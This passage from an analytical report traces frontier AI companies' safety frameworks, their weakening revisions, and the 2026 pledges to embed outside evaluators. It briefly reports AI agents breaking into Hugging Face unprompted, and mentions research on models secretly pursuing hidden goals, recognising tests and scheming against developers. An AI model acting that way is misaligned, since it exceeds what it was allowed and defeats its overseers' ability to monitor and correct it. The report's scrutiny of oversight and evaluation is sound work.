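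Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, and METR published a general description of such policies a week later. The British government was then preparing a summit on AI safety and asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a team to prepare for catastrophic risks and said it was writing its own policy. It released a first version, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

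Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft on the day the summit opened. Amazon and Microsoft also published theirs that month. Some signatories, including the French developer Mistral, had still not published one at the end of 2025.

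Anthropic considers it a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and DeepMind took eight. Meta and xAI took almost seventeen months, and the government deadline explains their timing better than Anthropic's example does.

OpenAI is the hardest case to judge. It announced its policy five weeks after Anthropic's, which is enough time to respond to a competitor but little time to set up a new team. It had also promised the White House in July 2023 to test its models for biological and cyber risks. So some of the work was probably already under way, and Anthropic's announcement, the British request or both may have sped it up.

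The wording of the frameworks suggests that later adopters borrowed at least as much from OpenAI and DeepMind as from Anthropic. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The basic structure is the same, but the large rivals did not adopt Anthropic's most distinctive feature, its numbered safety levels. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in four categories, one of which, persuasion, had no counterpart in Anthropic's policy. Microsoft later used a similar four-step scale, and Amazon's term "critical capability thresholds" resembles DeepMind's "critical capability levels".

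One detail in DeepMind's policy points to Anthropic's influence. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, set at two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, within a single year. In February 2025, DeepMind revised its own threshold for the same danger and gave as an example a doubling of the rate of 2020 to 2024. Such an unusual match suggests that one team had read the other's policy, though both could have chosen "twice the recent rate" independently.

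Anthropic probably led rivals to publish their first frameworks sooner and gave governments a working example to cite. Without Anthropic, METR would still have been promoting the idea, and the labs would still have been testing for the same dangers.

### Frameworks in practice

OpenAI's framework changed the company's conduct in at least one case. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI released an agent that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definite proof that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as highly capable in biology and added monitoring and filters, which can cost a company sales. The precaution, the reasoning and the type of safeguard were all close to Anthropic's.

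Other companies were less diligent. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published any safety documentation for the model. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for finalizing its draft policy. The version it released in August limited dishonesty, but a model could meet xAI's standard for release if it lied less than half the time on a public test of whether models lie under pressure. This is an unusually clear case of nominal adoption, because the framework had a number and a test but set the limit where it would rarely block a release.

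Anthropic did not follow its own policy perfectly either. Anthropic (2026) admits that after the first year it found it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the effect on safety minimal, and its reporting of such a short delay shows that it was at least checking its own compliance.

A more important change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, when version 2.2 narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that someone making a weapon would be more likely to get around the filters than to steal the weights. That may well be right, but the company met the ASL-3 security standard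 only after narrowing it.

### What rivals left out

METR has compared the frameworks several times. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers. METR read each document for shared components, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting development or deployment, and rules on when to test. The comparison shows how widely the basic design has spread, but METR did not grade the policies.

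*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve developers on how they identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks, using 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost none of the developers had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specified the capabilities that would make them pause development, or described a systematic search for dangers nobody had yet thought of.

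Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 per cent. A race to the top in which every company matched the best of its rivals would therefore raise the weakest framework's score more than sixfold, but still only to about half the marks. The standard comes from older industries with well-understood hazards, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is.

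The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, assesses what AI companies do as well as what they publish. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, it collected evidence on 35 indicators, and eight outside experts graded eight companies. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. The other five, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, scored between 0.98 and 1.17. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

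OpenAI and DeepMind had gained 0.21 and 0.32 points since the previous edition that summer, while Anthropic had gained only 0.03. This pattern is consistent with companies catching up to a leader, although the differences are small and the indicators had changed between editions. The lowest-scoring companies were not catching up much, and they are the ones a careful developer most needs protection from.

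### Clauses about competitors

From the beginning, the frameworks allowed for rivals behaving badly. A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards, or continue instead of pausing, because of what others have done. METR's 2023 description suggested such a clause so that careful developers would not have to pause while careless ones continued.

Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's clause broadened. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to press the American government to regulate.

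DeepMind's February 2025 revision made its adoption of the framework's measures depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Meta set its thresholds by asking whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's dangerous release could make Meta's own model acceptable. Clauses tied to rivals' behavior spread about as readily as the frameworks, and it is just as hard to tell who copied whom, because METR had suggested such clauses in 2023.

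Williams and Freund worry that when Anthropic calls its earlier commitments unrealistic, other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own, particularly commitments to pause, without adding anything in return. Competitor clauses make it easier to weaken commitments. Once one developer drops a filter, a second can invoke its clause and do the same, and a third then has two examples to cite. Developers also know little about each other's precautions, so a company could relax a safeguard because it wrongly believed a rival's precautions were inadequate.

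A clause that permits only small increases in risk can still allow a large increase over time. Suppose each new release may raise the total risk from AI by up to 5 per cent over the level created by existing models. If ten releases in a row each raised it by the full 5 per cent, all of them would comply, but the total risk would end up 63 per cent higher than at the start because the increases compound.

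### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced most of the old policy. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

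Anthropic therefore keeps some of its old commitments, including the ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do, and has turned the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. The table lists the main differences.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards, subject to the competitor clause | No general commitment; delays promised only in certain competitive situations |
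| Protecting weights from theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended to the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one Anthropic must argue in writing that it has made the risk acceptable | One threshold, at the higher level; a "strong argument" recommended to the industry |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | A separate category |
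| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Plans | Safeguards for future levels, mostly undefined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, also covering some unreleased models |

Anthropic described what had and had not worked. Its staff had built better filters because of the policy, and ASL-3 had proved affordable. Other companies had adopted similar standards, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require published frameworks. But the thresholds had not led to agreement about the risks, and governments had moved slowly. A single company might also be unable to provide some safeguards for more advanced models. RAND, an American research institute, had described the highest of its security levels for model weights as "currently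 not possible".

Anthropic makes its new promises about competitors in an appendix. It will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. One careless developer near the frontier would release Anthropic from both promises. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, though not necessarily by delaying anything. Williams and Freund welcome this last commitment and encourage other companies to copy it.

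They also point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position. It used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals had none. It now promises weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. If every developer took the new approach, each could wait for the others indefinitely.

### The threshold that Anthropic reached

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 requires that at least 200 employees receive the complete text of each Risk Report, which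 previously went to all staff with ordinary clearance. It also requires Anthropic to tell the public whenever it has removed material. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December.

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also revised the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and AI doing the research is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, 3-fold from more computing and 3-fold from better algorithms. At double the speed, two years of progress fit into one, so effective computing power grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Version 3.4 adds that the threshold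 does not count as crossed if AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, it had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Outside assessors had already suspected that Anthropic was close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

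Under version 2.2, a model that caused such an acceleration would have required security strong enough to resist theft by states. The current policy instead commits Anthropic to goals such as logging and monitoring all its important AI development work, and to an outside review if it has cut significant material from a Risk Report. The company dropped the stricter requirement less than nine months before it concluded it had reached this level. Its leaders had thought such capabilities reasonably likely within two years.

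### The charge of broken promises

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, denies that a voluntary pause was ever a central aim of these policies. He says they were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks. He also argues that the old rules encouraged poor judgement, because Anthropic might have had to stop for years if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, which gave its staff a strong reason to conclude that none had. He thinks pausing alone in the present political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money.

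Critics reply that Anthropic's employees repeatedly told outsiders, over several years, that the policy bound the company to stop under certain conditions, and that some people chose jobs partly on that basis. They add that a company isn't bound by a commitment it can rewrite when the conditions are about to be met.

The documents give each side some support. The opening of version 2.2 reads like a promise to the public, and an ordinary reader would not have guessed that the promise depended on what competitors did. But a footnote contained the competitor clause, and METR had recommended such clauses at the start. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed itself to pausing alone. He is less convinced that many people relied on that impression, because he has seen few specific examples. He also rejects the idea that the company can change its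 policy at will, since he pushed for this revision for a year. He has a large personal interest in the company's success.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would not keep. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it has.

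The dispute about intentions matters less to rivals than the result. Anthropic showed that a company could pay for ASL-3 filters and still grow quickly. But it withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it, so a competitor deciding whether to honour its own promise now has no example of a company that stopped and survived.

### Changes that readers could miss

A company can also weaken a policy gradually, through revisions that few people read closely. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of this weakening a reader could detect from the company's own explanation of its changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that could be found and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies.

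Zhu counted a change to a commitment as material if it altered who had to act, how binding the commitment was, or its timing, scope, consequences or level of disclosure. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If, for example, a company announced that it had made its testing rules "less prescriptive" but didn't mention that it had dropped a particular test, Zhu counted the change as partly announced.

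Eight of the revisions came with an explanation from the company, and together they contained 392 material changes. The explanations left out 118 of these changes and only partly announced another 134. The share of silent changes was 30 per cent counting only those left out, or 64 per cent counting the partly announced ones as well.

Most revisions weakened the frameworks. Across all twelve, companies weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, or 75 per cent. They were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the stricter measure, 70 per cent of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. In September 2025, for instance, DeepMind deleted the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI research, leaving only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", and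 told readers that it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI had once committed to continue enabling outside research and government access. Its 2025 version replaced this with an option to use outside evaluators, and its list of twelve changes did not mention the replacement.

Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five revisions of its safety policy, which no other developer in the study has done. It did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. In announcing that version, Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its commitments, but it did not disclose 58 of the 86 material changes by the stricter measure, or 27 by the lenient one. For example, it did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

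These figures depend on many judgements about wording. Claude models did much of the first coding and all of the independent checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes. The models often disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, so the 64 per cent figure is less certain than the 30 per cent one. They agreed much better on whether a commitment had weakened. The count also gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a promise to pause. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, but a developer that wants to be open about its revisions could publish a marked-up copy.

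### Copying the reports or the retreat

Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy the new parts of its policy. Karnofsky now expects less from the wording of frameworks than he once did. He now thinks that employees who believe in a policy do good work under it, and that other companies then compete to match the parts of that work that outsiders can see.

Outsiders can see a fair amount of Anthropic's safety reasoning and can check its deadlines. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a chain of claims about whether its models might secretly pursue goals of their own, starting with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company gave itself until January 2027 to build a system that finds ways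 round its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined. Anthropic reported success in October 2026. It chose that goal and judged the result itself, so a rival could copy the format and pick easier goals.

In March 2026 Williams and Freund found no other frontier developer explaining in a structured way why it had decided to proceed despite the risks. Some of the same information may reach governments privately, because new rules in California and the European Union require developers to submit risk assessments. A rival that already writes a confidential report for regulators could publish one with less work, though it also has less reason to. Amodei does not seem to be relying on imitation, since he put risk assessment requirements first among five principles for new legislation in his November essay.

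Zhu's data give an early indication of whether rivals copied the retreat. Six developers made substantial revisions in 2026.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent on the stricter measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, version 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
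| Naver (South Korea), version 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, June | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation published |

In 2026, Anthropic weakened more commitments than any of the other companies, both in number and as a share of the commitments it changed. DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they weakened, and Meta added 57 new ones. So far this does not look like a general collapse led by Anthropic. xAI substantially weakened its framework four months after Anthropic, but there is little reason to attribute this to Anthropic's example, because xAI had already weakened the policy in 2025 and has never explained any of its revisions.

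OpenAI is missing from the table because the last revision of its framework that the study covers is from April 2025, before version 3.0. OpenAI weakened 30 commitments and strengthened two in that revision, when Anthropic was still promising not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

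## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: the 2026 pledges

A developer's safety framework sets out its promises, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's own account of whether it keeps them. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. The heads of four rival companies voiced support within days, and by mid-November OpenAI had announced its own programme. Dated documents from these roughly two months show how the practice spread from one company to another and which parts OpenAI did not adopt.

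### From testing models to working inside companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. In its summary of one such evaluation, of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. It took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

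Evaluators had been asking for more access since at least 2024. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, set out the reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A developer's staff may use a powerful model long before the public gets it, so a test just before release can come too late. Much of the danger also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every copy of a model, and evaluators can't learn about those by questioning the model.

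On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outsiders ongoing "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) adds that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

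Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees are based. Gyges is right about METR's lack of power, but an evaluator that cannot stop a release can still warn the public about it, so its effectiveness as a check depends heavily on what it is allowed to publish.

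### What the rivals said

Sam Altman replied the same day. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes the reply as a pledge that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic. Altman used Amodei's phrase, "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, also responded favourably, but by 15 September he was promoting a different idea. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release. A rival's engineers would know where to look for faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them, and no developer is likely to give them the access an employee has.

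Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported outside evaluation. An open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), cites posts by all five executives as calls for companies to embed outside organisations. An executive can support a practice for the whole industry without committing their own company to go first. Altman's promise is the easiest of the four responses to check, because it named a level of access that people could compare with what OpenAI later provided.

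The executives also had reason to be wary of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower race. A company in the lead could benefit from rules that held everyone in place. That objection applies more to the speed limits elsewhere in Amodei's essay than to the evaluators, whom Anthropic had promised to admit on its own.

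### The White House Accord

On 29 September the Trump administration released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had supported embedded evaluators two weeks earlier.

Under the Accord, each company commits to having an internal team that monitors risks, internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether those controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the findings. The term "auditor or evaluator" is so broad that a company could meet its commitment either by admitting six researchers for a year or by hiring an accountancy firm to read its documents for a fortnight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what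 independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out.

The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies may still feel pressure to comply, because one of the task force's vice-chairs, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon,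 and they have seen what happened when those talks failed.

The Accord moves Google, Meta and SpaceX from general support to a promise with a date, though the auditor they hire does not have to be embedded. Google DeepMind and Meta have some experience of closer scrutiny. They joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a METR pilot that assessed the risk of developers losing control of their models, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR. The pilot's first report came out in May 2026, four months before Amodei's pledge. Amazon has also worked with METR on such assessments, but METR's website does not list xAI as a partner.

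### The two programmes compared

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work and that it was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

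The AI Evaluator Forum's letter provides a standard for judging both programmes. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which could expect more work if companies took their advice. They asked for at least

- evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings;
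- several organisations with different expertise, which can say publicly where they disagree;
- openness about methods, findings and terms, with redactions limited to purposes such as protecting intellectual property, privacy and public safety;
- protection from retaliation, including funding that would survive an unflattering report;
- the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

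The table sets the terms of three of the arrangements side by side.

| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Six people; selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
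| Contact with employees | Anthropic pledged the same access as its own risk assessors | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with others | None listed in Transluce's published terms |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information, but has no veto over conclusions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
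| Funding | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace; METR's September evaluation was unpaid | OpenAI supplies computing and tools | No payment; OpenAI supplies computing and equipment |
| Duration | Pledged as permanent | Four months | Six weeks from early December |

Anthropic comes closer to meeting the Forum's conditions on access and duration but does worse on business ties. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to sell AI services to large companies and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, so Accenture, Faculty's parent company, has a good deal to lose by offending Anthropic. The Next Web also reported that Anthropic was paying for Faculty's evaluation but acknowledged that such work should not operate this way.

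Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises a similar doubt. Its researchers will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training, but mainly to help OpenAI's staff make improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which may be useful to OpenAI without outsiders learning much from it.

METR is working with both companies, so its two roles can be compared without a difference in evaluator. At OpenAI, it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. At Anthropic, METR has already assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's research as a whole, which would be hard for a team confined to one training run.

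### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce will see some of OpenAI's internal information that evaluators have not generally had before. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and Transluce had little reason to understate what it had negotiated.

Other critics said the evaluators would miss some problems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Evaluators can request a document if they know to ask for it, but they may learn that a problem exists only when an engineer mentions it.

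Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could check the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company considerable control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

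OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The claim about standards is only partly true. No standard binds the industry, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and Transluce intends to use another Forum standard, AEF-1, to report the conditions it worked under.

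The dispute had become more bitter in October, when NPR reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, who said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators. He later called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". In NPR's November report, OpenAI defended the evaluation programme but did not explain the dismissals, so its replies neither support nor rule out a connection between the two. The former employees may hold a grievance, but Korbak's complaint about access matches the terms that OpenAI's partners published. The case also shows a gap in the Forum's conditions, which protect evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who help them.

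OpenAI's programme is more than nominal adoption. Transluce can read models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, and Apollo can examine unfinished versions of models. Developers usually guard both closely. But OpenAI left out unrestricted conversations, internal messages and an open-ended stay, the parts most likely to reveal something nobody had planned to show.

### What the evaluators may publish

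For a time, Anthropic also fell short of its first announcement. On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that until at least 5 October both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. That was three weeks after Amodei had promised evaluators the freedom to publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the dispute. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working at two labs at once, a rule that could have forced METR to use separate teams or choose between the labs.

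Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its work with evaluators, and that previous evaluators had chosen their own methods and decided what to publish. Anthropic reserves the right to check and approve reports from firms new to its models until it knows those firms better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it usually removes only secret details, and that evaluators are free to disclose when the cuts are large. One of Reuters' sources thought that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. A week later Anthropic announced the METR team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company would have no veto over the team's conclusions, though it could require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

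METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

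Anthropic's reason is consistent with its concern about the pace of AI, since a detailed account of how the company speeds up research could help rivals do the same. A company protecting a commercial lead would also give this reason. Readers cannot tell which motive mattered more, and they cannot check METR's reasoning against the missing evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder for readers to rely on the conclusions alone.

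Even so, the arrangement had improved since 1 September, when Anthropic could still edit METR's summary of its Mythos 5.1 evaluation. By November, Anthropic could remove facts, but METR wrote the conclusions and could tell readers what was missing. The report was inconvenient for Anthropic, because NPR found that it had raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds better AI, and some people cited it in calls for new regulation. The report is an example of Amodei's third route of influence, disclosure that helps the public oversee the industry, though it came from an outside evaluator.

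### What the order of events can show

Altman made his promise on the day Amodei published his essay and in the same words, which is strong evidence that Anthropic influenced its timing and wording. Altman answered before OpenAI could have lost a recruit or a customer over the issue, so the influence did not work in the way Amodei usually describes. A public challenge from a leading competitor seems to have been enough, at least to produce a promise.

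The Accord came 17 days after Altman's pledge, so it cannot explain why he made the pledge, but it may well explain why OpenAI acted on it. OpenAI presented its November programme as meeting its commitments under the Accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's pledge. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry", but does not claim that Anthropic's pledge led to it.

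Both companies were also responding to the same event. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone asking them to. Amodei cites this incident as one of two developments that convinced him AI companies had to slow down, the other being AI's growing ability to build its successors. OpenAI had even more reason to act, since the agents were its own. Before Anthropic made any pledge, OpenAI had already cooperated with two outside evaluators who investigated the incident, and METR published its investigation on 26 August.

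Political pressure was also growing, and American politicians were discussing urgent regulation in early September. On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Politico reported that OpenAI was backing a House bill to require embedded evaluators. Members of both parties are unlikely to have agreed on such a bill in three days, so the idea was probably circulating in Congress before Anthropic adopted it. Anthropic was also under pressure from its own staff. That week a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and several current employees had publicly supported him.

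Two months earlier, in July, Hassabis of Google DeepMind had separately called for an American-led standards body to test advanced models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September. According to a CNN report summarised by Rubio-Licht, Hassabis's essay started the talks, which were under way before that month's alarm about AI. Hassabis wanted a shared body to test models before release, whereas embedded evaluators follow a company's work from the inside. But Anthropic was at least partly following a competitor on the general principle of outside testing.

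Evaluators did most of the design work. Apollo wrote at the end of September that it had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator for a couple of months, so it began before Amodei's essay. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could well have admitted outsiders for a few weeks or months on limited terms without prompting from Anthropic. The terms it announced in November look much like that. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) shows that by 22 September OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and for the right to request redactions.

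Anthropic's clearest contribution was therefore the phrase "employee-like access", which describes the part of the practice that OpenAI has not yet delivered. Former employees, outside researchers and journalists all used the phrase to criticise OpenAI's programme, and OpenAI felt obliged to answer them. This pressure to explain why its evaluators lack an employee's access is the beginning of a norm, even if only one other company has tried to meet it.

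Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's will run longer. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access afterward, but they have not settled the details. If Transluce publishes something damaging and OpenAI still grants it access again on better terms, that will be stronger evidence of a changed practice than the executives' September posts.

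## Holding back a model

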